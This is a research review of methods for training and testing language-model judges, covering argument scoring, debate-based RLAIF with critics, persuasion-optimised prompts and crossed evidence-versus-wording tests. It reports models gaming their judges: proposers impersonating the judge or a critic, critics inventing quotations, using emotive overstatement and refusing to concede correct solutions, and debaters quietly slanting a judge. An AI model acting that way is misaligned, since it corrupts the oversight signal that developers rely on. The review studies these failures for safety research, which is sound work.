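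Anyone who disagrees with a verdict can see which score produced it. But the formula lets weak arguments accumulate. Ten supporting arguments that each score 0.2 have a combined strength of 0.89, enough to make a claim "true" despite an objection that scores 0.5. The prompt asks for unique arguments, but if one repeats another, the formula still counts both.

Freedman and colleagues trained the scoring model in two stages. It first learned to reproduce the scores that an untrained model gave when asked, which by itself hardly changed the accuracy of the verdicts. It then learned from the correct verdict on each claim. This is possible because the formula is differentiable, so training can trace an error in the verdict back to the scores that caused it. The team tested the method on 750 claims divided equally between the three verdicts, and on 1,746 real-world claims that fact-checkers had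 examined. They also measured how closely the scores' ranking of arguments matched their order of quality, with 1 meaning a perfect match. All the systems in the table use Qwen3-8B, and guessing would get 33% on both sets of claims.

| Method | Balanced claims | Real-world claims | Ordering of arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with untrained scores | 58.5% | 40.6% | 0.88 |
| Formula with scores trained on verdicts | 67.7% | 46.0% | 0.71 |
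| The same, with extra training on paraphrases and rankings | 58.4% | 46.6% | 0.92 |
| Direct answer after supervised fine-tuning | 65.9% | 44.6% | – |
| Direct answer after reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 48.5% | – |

Training on verdicts made the verdicts more accurate but the ordering of arguments worse. One possible reason is that the scoring model can reduce its error by recognising whether a claim is true and giving the correct side high scores, however good its arguments are. If so, the model is rating the conclusion instead of the argument, a fault Zahraei and colleagues found in models. Freedman and colleagues suggest that noise in their data is a partial cause. GPT-5 wrote the arguments used to test the ordering, so the test doesn't measure human judgement.

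The extra training rewarded the model for giving paraphrases equal scores and better arguments higher scores. It restored the ordering, but accuracy on the balanced claims fell back to its original level. A developer who wants a model to judge arguments therefore can't rely on the accuracy of its verdicts alone.

The balanced test may also be easier than it looks, because its uncertain claims came from a different collection than its true and false ones, and a model could learn to tell the collections apart. The method doesn't use any outside sources, so a plausible falsehood can get a high score.

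### A model that became consistent but no more accurate

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether rewarding good moral arguments improves moral judgement. It uses "validity" to mean that a judgement is sound, for example because it matches the accepted moral of a fable, rather than that a conclusion follows from its premises.

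The 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 extracted 185 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*, and translated each into formulas. A program called Z3 then checked whether a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both, and 156 dilemmas passed. This check can't establish which duty matters more, and it depends on the translation. The researchers gave Gemma-4 an example in which a man steals bread for a starving child. That example would fail the check, because its premise states that he stole the bread, which contradicts the duty not to steal.

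A smaller Gemma-4, called 4B, then argued each dilemma from five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism. It wrote eight answers at a time and judged them itself, using the taxonomy of argument quality from the first section. It compared all 28 pairs in both orders. If its preference reversed with the order, which is called a presentation flip, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers converted the results into scores with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows ties:

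P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + νe^b)

Here a and b are the answers' scores, and ν is a number above 1. If ν is 2 and the scores are equal, each answer wins a third of the time and they tie the other third. Training subtracted a length penalty from each answer's score, then made an answer more likely if its result was above the average of the other seven. Because the judge and the writer were the same model, the judge changed during training too.

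The researchers then tested the model on moral questions it had not trained on.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation flips on ambiguous moral choices | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Siding with the narrator, whichever side tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Choosing the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

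The model became more decisive and less sensitive to order, but it remained about as sycophantic as before and got slightly worse at interpreting fables (by 3.1 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8). The model itself scored the hedging and framing measures. When the 31-billion-parameter model rescored the same answers, it classified 54.3% as accepting the user's framing before training and 58.6% afterwards. The two models' scores differ so much that the true rate is unknown, but both increased after training.

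Training also changed how the model wrote. Between its first and second pass through the dilemmas, its use of "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation, and it gave fewer reasons and concessions, using "because", "though" and "even if" less often. The judge had rewarded this directly, since "must" and "should" were more strongly associated with high scores than any other feature the researchers report. The same change appeared under all five ethical viewpoints. It also appeared in a separate run on dilemmas that a model had invented, so it didn't come from the style of the novels.

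Much of the increase in "must" and "should" accompanied longer answers, and after controlling for length the increase was only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Answers grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite the length penalty. The penalty compared each answer only with the others in its group, so it had no effect when all eight got longer.

The judge also gave separate verdicts on logic, rhetoric and the handling of the dispute. Its overall preference correlated least with rhetoric (0.53, compared with 0.68 for logic and 0.94 for the handling of the dispute). This is only weak evidence that rhetoric influenced the judge least, because the same model gave all the verdicts. If it mistook firm wording for good reasoning, its preference for firm wording would appear as a preference for logic.

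Greater consistency in one role did not carry over to another. When the model judged pairs of human-written arguments from IBM-ArgQ-30k (Gretz et al.), its rate of presentation flips rose from 29.9% before training to 38.5% after. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt were also enough to make the original model consistent on moral choices without training. It flipped on only 2.1% of ambiguous choices and its sycophancy fell to 26.8%, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

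De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to use whatever premise is most readily available, usually the one the user supplied, but they have not tested this explanation.

The study can't show that training on the verdicts of a separate judge, whether a person or another model, would fail in the same way, because no run used one. The change in style might come from self-judging or from rewarding argument quality in general. A fixed judge wouldn't change along with the model, though it could have its own preference for firm wording. The researchers also trained only one size of model and ran each version once. The study does establish that a model can become much more consistent without judging better, which is a reason to measure accuracy separately in any training of this kind, including contests decided by a separate judge.

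### Updating beliefs by the right amount

Consistency also applies to degrees of belief. For example, a judge that gives a claim a 70% chance of being true should give its negation 30%. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, found that small models came closer to following such rules after training on texts they had generated themselves. But a judge can follow these rules and still have badly mistaken beliefs, so it also needs to change its beliefs by the right amount when it sees new evidence.

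Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to do this by recommending flights. Each of 624 simulated travellers had fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights, then learned which one the traveller wanted. The researchers also wrote a program, the Bayesian Assistant, that solves the task exactly using Bayes' rule:

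P(type | choice) = P(choice | type) × P(type) / P(choice)

Suppose there are only three types of traveller, all equally likely. One always takes the cheapest flight, one the shortest, and one the flight with the fewest stops. The options are a cheap flight with one stop, a short direct flight, and a third that isn't the best on price, length or stops. A traveller chooses the direct flight.

A traveller who wanted the cheapest flight would never choose this one, and the other two types always would. The probability of this choice is therefore 0 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 2/3. The probability that the traveller wants the shortest flight rises from 1/3 to (1 × 1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2. The probability for fewest stops also rises to 1/2, and that for cheapest falls to 0. If the shortest flight in the next round isn't the one with the fewest stops, the assistant can only guess which of the two the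 traveller wants.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues fine-tuned some models on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong, and others on the travellers' actual choices. The table shows how often each recommended the right flight for new sets of options. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Model | Untrained, after five rounds | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
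|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian Assistant itself reached 81%, and people reached 47%. The untrained models in the table hardly improved after the first round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. The trained models also did better at recommending hotels and at shopping for real products online.

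The model probably learned more from the assistant's guesses than from the correct answers because the guesses depended only on the evidence available so far. In the example, two travellers who made the same first choice might want different flights in the second round. A model trained on the correct answers would then have to recommend different flights based on identical evidence.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined how the trained Gemma models reached their recommendations. The model trained on the assistant's guesses matched the assistant's choice 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. When the researchers altered the first model's internal representation of the traveller's preferences, its recommendations often changed as Bayes' rule would predict.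 The second model's recommendations did so little more often than chance. Even so, the researchers conclude that the first model only partly uses its beliefs as a true Bayesian would.

These results suggest a problem with labelling arguments by whether their conclusions turned out to be true. A weak argument for a true conclusion would get the same label as a strong one, even though it should change a judge's mind much less. A developer could instead label each argument by how much its evidence should change a judge's belief. No one seems to have published a test of this.

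Doing this with arguments would be harder than with flights, where the program knows exactly what each type of traveller would choose. For an argument, someone has to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the conclusion were true, and how likely if it were false. A developer could start with invented cases that state these probabilities, such as a medical test with a known error rate, and then test whether the skill carries over to ordinary arguments. Long debates could also be difficult, since *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing strategic games at first updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but did so less and less well as the games went on.

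## Training models by having them debate

Developers can also use debate to train the debaters. A judge decides each debate, and training makes the debaters more likely to use the kinds of argument that win. In most of these experiments, the judge is a model whose parameters stay frozen while the debaters learn. The judge therefore does not learn to weigh arguments, and if its verdicts become more accurate, it is because the debaters have given it better material.

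The experiments below measure how accurate the verdicts are or how good the debaters' own answers become. None tests whether a model trained as a debater is a better judge.

### Early experiments

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made debaters more persuasive without training them. Their strongest debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade. The debaters could read and quote a science-fiction story, while the judge had to answer a question about it without reading the story itself. Model judges were right 76% of the time after debate and 54% after consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Human judges were right 88% and 78% of the time. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

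Some of this advantage probably comes from supplying evidence that the judge lacks. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate helps less in such experiments when the judge can read the story.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to debate the same kind of question. They first fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, on people's verdicts, partly because the original version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, and then froze it. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants made no difference.

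After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. Their rebuttals seem to have mattered little. The judge was right 77% of the time with debate, and 75% of the time when it read speeches from two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches.

### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a 2026 experiment in which a Google DeepMind team tested debate on more capable models and harder problems. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces human ratings with a model's verdicts.

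A proposer solves a competition mathematics problem, and a critic comments on the solution. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both parts. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which can solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. It reads the solution and the critique and decides whether the final answer is right.

The judge votes eight times on each debate. The proposer's reward is the share of votes it wins, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. If the proposer wins six votes, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The critic therefore gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. Neither player's reward depends on the correct answers, which the team used only to measure the results.

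After training, a developer would keep only the proposer's first answer. According to the team's summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic may therefore lie, as long as its attacks lead the proposer to give correct answers.

The team measured reward hacking by how well the judge's verdicts tracked the truth. Accuracy alone can hide a decline in the judge, because a judge that approves everything will be right more often as the proposer improves. The table shows a hypothetical judge at two points in training, judging 100 solutions each time.

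| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions that the judge approves | 60 of 70 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong solutions that the judge approves | 10 of 30 | 18 of 20 |
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 80% | 80% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.52 | 0.15 |

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Its formula is:

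(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge approves, and FN and TN are the numbers of right and wrong solutions it rejects. In the late case this gives (78 × 2 − 18 × 2) / √(96 × 80 × 20 × 4) = 0.15. The judge is still right 80% of the time, but it now approves 18 of the 20 wrong solutions.

In the real experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily when there was no critic, even as the proposer's reward rose. The proposer's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Accuracy peaked at 77.3% when the correct answers were used as the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points).

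The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points because a developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and would probably keep training after it had started to fall.

The team estimated a 99.87% chance that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The evidence also comes from only a few runs, with four of debate, three of the version without a critic, and one of the version with correct answers.

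Besides adding a critic, the debate runs also used a quarter of the usual learning rate and trained the proposer on only half of each batch. Slower learning alone might delay reward hacking, and the team reports no run without a critic at the lower rate.

However, the proposers trained with and without a critic learned different habits. Without a critic, the proposer began inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks, and by 60% almost all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the impersonation did not become common, though the proposer still relied on shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

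When the judge saw a second solution instead of a critique and had to choose the better one, reward hacking set in faster than when it judged a single solution, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. So letting a judge compare two arguments doesn't guarantee that the better one will win.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks until it won almost every debate. The judge favoured length, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. A judge that rejects nearly everything gives right and wrong solutions almost the same reward, which leaves the proposer with little to learn from.

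The team then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones. Training went similarly under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. However, the limits could lead the judge to approve a flawed solution. A critic can point out an arithmetic slip in 150 words, but it may need more to explain a subtle error in a long proof.

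The limits also did not stop other kinds of rhetoric. The critic still used bold text and capitals, and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic errors. Telling it to be honest had no lasting effect. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution.

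The team also tried a weakened judge, with its reasoning turned off and its replies limited to fewer than 50 words. Critics facing this judge routinely invented quotations from the solution. Letting the proposer reply to the critique raised its accuracy considerably, almost to the level reached with the normal judge and a single critique. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a reply had made no difference. Rebuttals may therefore be useful mainly when the judge can't check a critique for itself.

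In another test, which came closer to training a judge, the team froze the proposer and used the correct answers to train the critic. The critic learned reasonably well when it was rewarded for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for getting the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or its verdicts too hard to change. Either way, a developer who has reliable labels would probably do better to train the judge on them directly.

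### Critics that learned to exploit the judge

Another team posted a smaller experiment on an online forum in 2026, with less encouraging results. It also used competition mathematics and rewarded the critic for every rejection. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model.

The proposer's accuracy rose during training and ended between the levels reached by training without a critic and by training on correct answers. But in the version with the longest debates, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to use strong, emotive language to call every solution inadequate. It often began by agreeing that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly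 with a stronger judge.

The proposer improved while the judge got worse. This can happen if the judge still approves right solutions more often than wrong ones. If it approves 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, for example, most right solutions fail, but their average reward is still four times that of wrong ones, so training still reinforces them. This is enough for a developer who only wants better answers, but using the verdicts as labels to train a judge would teach it to reject good arguments.

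The Google DeepMind team thinks the problems in the forum experiment were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, and the experimenters had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, perhaps to leave room for improvement. A critic that mostly sees correct solutions has few real errors to find, so it can win only by making good work look bad. The forum critic could also write several times as much as the Google DeepMind critic. The forum experiment ran each version only once, so none of these explanations is certain.

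The table compares both experiments with Elasky and colleagues' study of untrained debaters, in which debate improved the labels for three of five model pairings.

| Experiment | Do the debaters learn? | How well the debating model solves the problems at the start | When the critic gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Yes | Slightly worse than the judge, which solves about 66% | When the judge rejects the solution |
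| Forum experiment | Yes | Already solves most of them | When the judge rejects the solution |
| Elasky and colleagues | No | Solves 61 to 74% | No reward, and it may agree with the solution |

The critic's objections are more informative when it is free to agree. If it objects to 90% of wrong solutions and 15% of right ones, an objection makes the odds that a solution is wrong six times higher. If training teaches it to object to everything, an objection alone is no evidence that the solution is wrong, and the judge has to check what the critic wrote.

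Elasky and colleagues examined samples of correct verdicts and found that some judges often hadn't verified the solution themselves. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge had verified it in 67 to 82% of cases after consultancy but only 16 to 31% after debate. In the successful pairings, the judge had verified it in 91 to 100% of cases after debate.

Debate helped only in pairings where the critic was better than the judge at checking solutions. Supporters of debate often argue that it should work because checking a solution is easier than finding one, but the debating model was better at checking than at solving in all five pairings, including those where debate didn't help. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later version of the work, describes the condition more simply, as a minimum level of ability in the judge. It is hard to tell these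 explanations apart with so few pairings.

The study labelled answers but didn't train any models, so it can't show that its conditions would last through training. It does suggest an easy first step, which is to test the critic and judge on problems with known answers. If the critic is no better than the judge at spotting errors, or the judge merely repeats the critic, training on the judge's verdicts is unlikely to go well.

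### Whether the critic has to learn too

Training both sides is expensive and unstable, so it would be useful to know whether an ordinary, untrained critic is enough. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this in 2026 without training any models. It generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. It then calculated what would happen if the proposer submitted the solution that the judge scored highest out of several, and the critic chose the critique that lowered the judge's score the most, also out of several.

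On programming problems, choosing solutions that the judge liked raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critique removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging critique gave no clear benefit over using an ordinary one.

The Google DeepMind team reached the opposite conclusion. In its preliminary runs, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and sometimes worse, possibly because reinforcement learning can discover tricks that the original model would almost never try, and a critic that doesn't learn may be unable to counter them. Arcadia Alignment's method, by contrast, can only choose among things the model already writes. Its main results also cover just 28 problems, and its debaters had no private reasoning. Critics sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real error, by which time the judge had reason to distrust them.

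### Optimising for persuasion instead of truth

No published study seems to have trained one judge on debates decided by the evidence and another on the same debates decided by persuasiveness. The closest comparison is *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025), which optimised the debaters' instructions but didn't train the debaters or the judges.

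The researchers started with 35 short prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. One prompt told the debater to use logical deduction, and another told it to invent data. Copies of a model with different prompts debated questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. After each of 20 rounds, the researchers discarded the worse half of each family and had a model write variations on the rest, except in one family of deliberately bad prompts, which they kept bad for comparison.

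In the persuasion version, a prompt scored well by winning debates. In the truth version, the researchers scored prompts in pairs, by whether the judge reached the right answer after the two debated. They measured how much less accurate the judge was on new questions than on the questions used for selection. This gap was smaller for the persuasion version in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions, by as much as 13.9 percentage points. Reedi and colleagues conclude that competition to persuade produces reasoning that transfers better to new questions.

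A smaller gap can also come from doing worse on the original questions. A method that scores 70% on those and 68% on new ones has a smaller gap than one that scores 85% and 75%, but the second method is more useful. Reedi and colleagues' accuracy results are therefore more relevant than the gap, though less striking. They report that the truth version often had higher accuracy on the original questions, and that the persuasion version frequently matched or exceeded it on new ones.

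Chance alone would also give the truth version a larger gap. Some experiments used only three questions to select prompts. Suppose that 35 equally good prompts each lead the judge to the right answer 70% of the time. About 12 of them would get all three questions right by luck (35 × 0.7³). Keeping those 12 would give 100% accuracy on the original questions and about 70% on new ones, even if the prompts contained nothing specific to the original questions. Selecting by wins avoids much of this effect because it doesn't directly select prompts for accuracy. This would explain why its advantage was often largest with few questions. With 100 questions, the truth version had a slightly smaller gap for the 32-billion-parameter model.

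A debater can also generalise well without reasoning well. When the Google DeepMind team trained on a fifth of its data, it found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. The team suggests that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. A debater that found a reliable trick for convincing the judge could therefore have a very small gap between its performance on training problems and on new ones.

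Reedi and colleagues offer some evidence that winning debates is linked to accuracy. In one experiment, prompts that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89. But that figure includes the deliberately bad prompts, which would strengthen the correlation even if the good prompts showed little pattern. In another experiment, the rationality prompts led for most of the 20 rounds, but the deception prompts overtook them in the last two. The researchers advise against optimising for persuasion alone.

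### What the theory does and doesn't guarantee

Theoretical work on debate tries to show that the best strategy for winning is to be honest. One difficulty is that a dishonest debater can break a false claim into many smaller ones and hide the error where nobody can find it in a reasonable time. Prover–estimator debate is a proposed solution. One model breaks up the claim, and a second estimates the probability that each part is true. The first model then picks a part for closer examination, and gains by finding one where the estimate is badly wrong. Under certain assumptions, honest debaters win.

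In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play a debate game in which one model breaks claims into parts. The models' estimates stayed unreliable, with an accuracy of around 60% for the smallest model. The model that broke up the claims hardly changed during training and often produced parts that had little to do with the claim. Guan and Hou argue that the problem is structural, because models won't necessarily learn a strategy even if it is the best one in theory. But they had little computing power and tested only models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their experiment shows that proving a strategy is the best one doesn't ensure that models can learn it, but it doesn't show that larger models would also fail.

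*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that a debate can reach the correct verdict and still influence the judge on questions nobody debated. There are usually many true arguments for a correct conclusion, and a debater can choose among them for reasons of its own. In the paper's example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe by selecting evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The verdict is correct, but the judge also picks up a suggestion about who is to blame.

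Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for a mathematical model of debate. One debater reports a probability at each step of a long calculation. The opponent can challenge any step, and the judge then checks only that step. Because every report is an estimate, the judge has to allow for small errors. A debater can therefore shift all its reports slightly in one direction with almost no effect on its chance of winning.

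Each shift reveals very little, but the information accumulates over many steps. If each shift has size Δ and there are T steps, the information that reaches the judge grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until nothing is left to reveal. A debater that halves the size of its shifts needs four times as many steps to convey the same amount.

The opponent can counter a steady bias by challenging the average error over many steps, since honest errors tend to cancel out and a steady bias doesn't. Averaging over four times as many steps reveals a bias half as large, but gives the judge more to check. This test catches only a steady bias, and nobody has an equally simple one for a biased choice of examples in ordinary language.

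The proof means that debate transcripts can be unsafe as training text even when the verdicts are correct, because a model could learn a slant from them that no verdict had tested. It doesn't show that trained debaters behave as it describes, or that the extra information is false, since maintenance may really have been neglected.

### Disputes without an answer key

All the experiments that trained debaters used questions with known answers, either in mathematics or about a story. The researchers needed those answers to detect reward hacking, but such questions also make the judge's job easier. A judge that can solve two thirds of the problems can often ignore the rhetoric and work out the answer itself, which it can't do when the dispute is about whether a town should fund a roundabout or a clinic.

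A single real error often invalidates a mathematical solution. Most policy arguments have some weakness, so a critic rewarded for every rejection could always find a valid objection. The judge would have to decide how much each objection mattered, as Cooper and colleagues' raters do when they score centrality and strength separately. Critics in the mathematics experiment were already learning to quibble about ambiguous wording, which sometimes won them a few votes, and ambiguity is much more common in ordinary arguments.

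The mathematics experiment also rewarded correct final answers, regardless of the reasoning behind them. In a dispute, the same reward would again give full credit to weak arguments that reach true conclusions.

The Google DeepMind team suggests that for questions without an answer key, researchers could measure results using a more powerful model's judgments in place of correct answers. This would catch tricks that fool only the weaker judge but miss any that fool both, as happened in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment, so experts would still need to rate samples of the arguments. Researchers could begin with empirical disputes that a systematic review has since settled, using a judge that hasn't seen the review, before moving on to questions where experts can rate the arguments but not the conclusion.

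## Testing whether a model has learned to judge on the merits

Training on rated arguments, logic exercises or debates can raise a model's scores without teaching it to weigh evidence. The model may have learned the style of the good examples, or it may accept more arguments of every kind. A tester can distinguish these possibilities by varying the evidence and the wording independently.

### Crossing evidence with wording

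In a crossed test, every argument comes in four versions, with strong or weak evidence and plain or forceful wording. In an argument for building a roundabout, the strong evidence could be that injury crashes halved at six crossroads randomly chosen to get roundabouts and stayed the same elsewhere. In the weak version, crashes halved elsewhere too. The tester writes both versions plainly, then makes a forceful copy of each by adding that no responsible council could ignore such results. The judge decides whether each version adequately supports building the roundabout.

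Suppose a judge does this for arguments on many subjects and accepts these shares of them:

| | Plain wording | Forceful wording |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weak evidence | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Strong evidence raises the acceptance rate by 0.50 for plain arguments and 0.35 for forceful ones, an average of 0.425. Forceful wording raises it by 0.05 for strong arguments and 0.20 for weak ones, an average of 0.125. On average, evidence therefore affects this judge's decisions more than three times as much as wording does. The averages don't show, however, that forceful wording helps weak arguments four times as much as strong ones.

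Part of that difference may arise because the judge already accepted 80% of the strong arguments, and that rate had less room to rise. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, accounts for this. It assumes that each argument gives the judge an impression of strength, that these impressions follow a bell curve, and that the judge accepts an argument when the impression is above a threshold.

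Two numbers then describe the judge. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the curves for strong and weak arguments, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. It is 0 midway between the curves, and a negative value means that the judge is readier to accept. If H is the acceptance rate for strong arguments and F is the rate for weak ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

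Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.842.

| Wording | z(H) | z(F) | Discrimination, d′ | Criterion, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.842 | −0.524 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Forceful | 1.036 | 0 | 1.04 | −0.52 |

Forceful wording made this judge more willing to accept arguments and worse at telling strong ones from weak ones. Its acceptance rate for weak arguments rose from 0.30 to 0.50. If the wording had only made the judge more willing to accept, the rate for strong arguments would have risen from 0.80 to 0.91, but it rose only to 0.85. If every argument were forceful, a stricter threshold could correct the judge's greater willingness to accept, but it couldn't restore its ability to tell strong arguments from weak ones.

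A loss of discrimination is also harder to detect than a change in readiness. With 100 separate arguments in each of the four cells, the standard error is about 0.28 for the change in d′ and 0.14 for the change in c. The fall of 0.33 in discrimination could easily be due to chance, while the shift of 0.36 in the criterion would be statistically significant. Detecting the fall four times out of five would take about 550 arguments per cell. Fewer would be enough if the judge rated the same arguments in both wordings, because differences between arguments would then add less noise.

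### Explanations that make judges readier to accept

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) used a similar design to study multimodal judges, which are models that assess images as well as text. They asked 14 models whether answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures were correct. The main set had 84 right answers and 96 wrong ones. The judges saw each answer alone or with a plain justification, step-by-step reasoning, or an argument that used one of 41 persuasion techniques. Right and wrong answers took the place of strong and weak evidence.

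| Average of 14 judges | No explanation | Plain justification | Step-by-step reasoning | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

All three kinds of explanation made the judges more willing to accept, with an average shift in c of 0.39 to 0.45. Discrimination rose by 0.04 to 0.09 on average, but the confidence intervals included zero. The only clear effect was therefore on willingness to accept, whereas forceful wording in the invented example also reduced discrimination.

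Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Tracking only accuracy would have missed most of the change. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate with explanations even though its rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 8 to 10 percentage points.

The persuasive arguments reduced the judges' rejection of wrong answers no more than the plain justifications did. Three models, two of which were also among the 14 judges, rated how rhetorical each of the 41 techniques was, and these ratings did not correlate with the size of the reduction. Threats cut the rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, and a dense, informative style cut it by 14.4. A test that compared only plain with forceful wording would have found almost no effect, and these judges might have passed it, so the test also needs a condition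 with no argument.

Two controls help explain the shift. Generic text that looked like an explanation but had no specific content made the judges slightly less ready to accept an answer (c rose by 0.08), and reasoning copied from a different question made them much less ready (c rose by 0.95). The judges were therefore responding to text that supported the particular answer, not simply to extra text.

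Explanations even overturned confident verdicts. Judges who had called an answer "definitely incorrect" accepted it 36 to 39% of the time when it came with a plausible explanation, and 10% of the time when it came with generic text. The 10% is a rough estimate of how often they would change their minds anyway.

Explanations affected the weaker open models most, lowering their rejection of wrong answers by an average of 20 points. Two proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. With a plain justification, Luna's rejection rate rose from 28% to 39% for wrong answers and fell from 23% to 17% for right ones, which raises d′ from about 0.17 to 0.67. Luna seems to have used the explanations to work out what to look for in the picture. But on a separate set of questions, Cai and colleagues found that explanations misled Luna as they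 did the other models.

Most of these judges were poor even without an explanation to read, accepting more than half of the wrong answers. The study also labels only the answer, so the judge is supposed to accept a right answer even if its explanation is useless. It shows how supporting text affects a judge that could check the facts for itself, which is only part of judging an argument on its merits.

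### Why consistency is not enough

A judge that accepted half of all arguments in every cell of the crossed test would be style-invariant, with a wording effect of zero, but its d′ would also be zero because it couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones. The conceptual reasoning judge had roughly this problem before its training, with ratings that were stable but often wrong. A test therefore also has to measure substance sensitivity, which is whether the judge changes its rating when the evidence or logic changes and the wording hardly does.

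The same gap affects tests that need no human labels. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had models compare six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. They measured how often a model's preference between two answers changed when the order was swapped. They also counted the fewest verdicts that would have to change for all of a model's preferences to fit a single ranking, since a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A contradicts itself.

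A judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect score by these formulas. So would a judge that always preferred the longer answer, because swapping the order of the answers doesn't change which one is longer.

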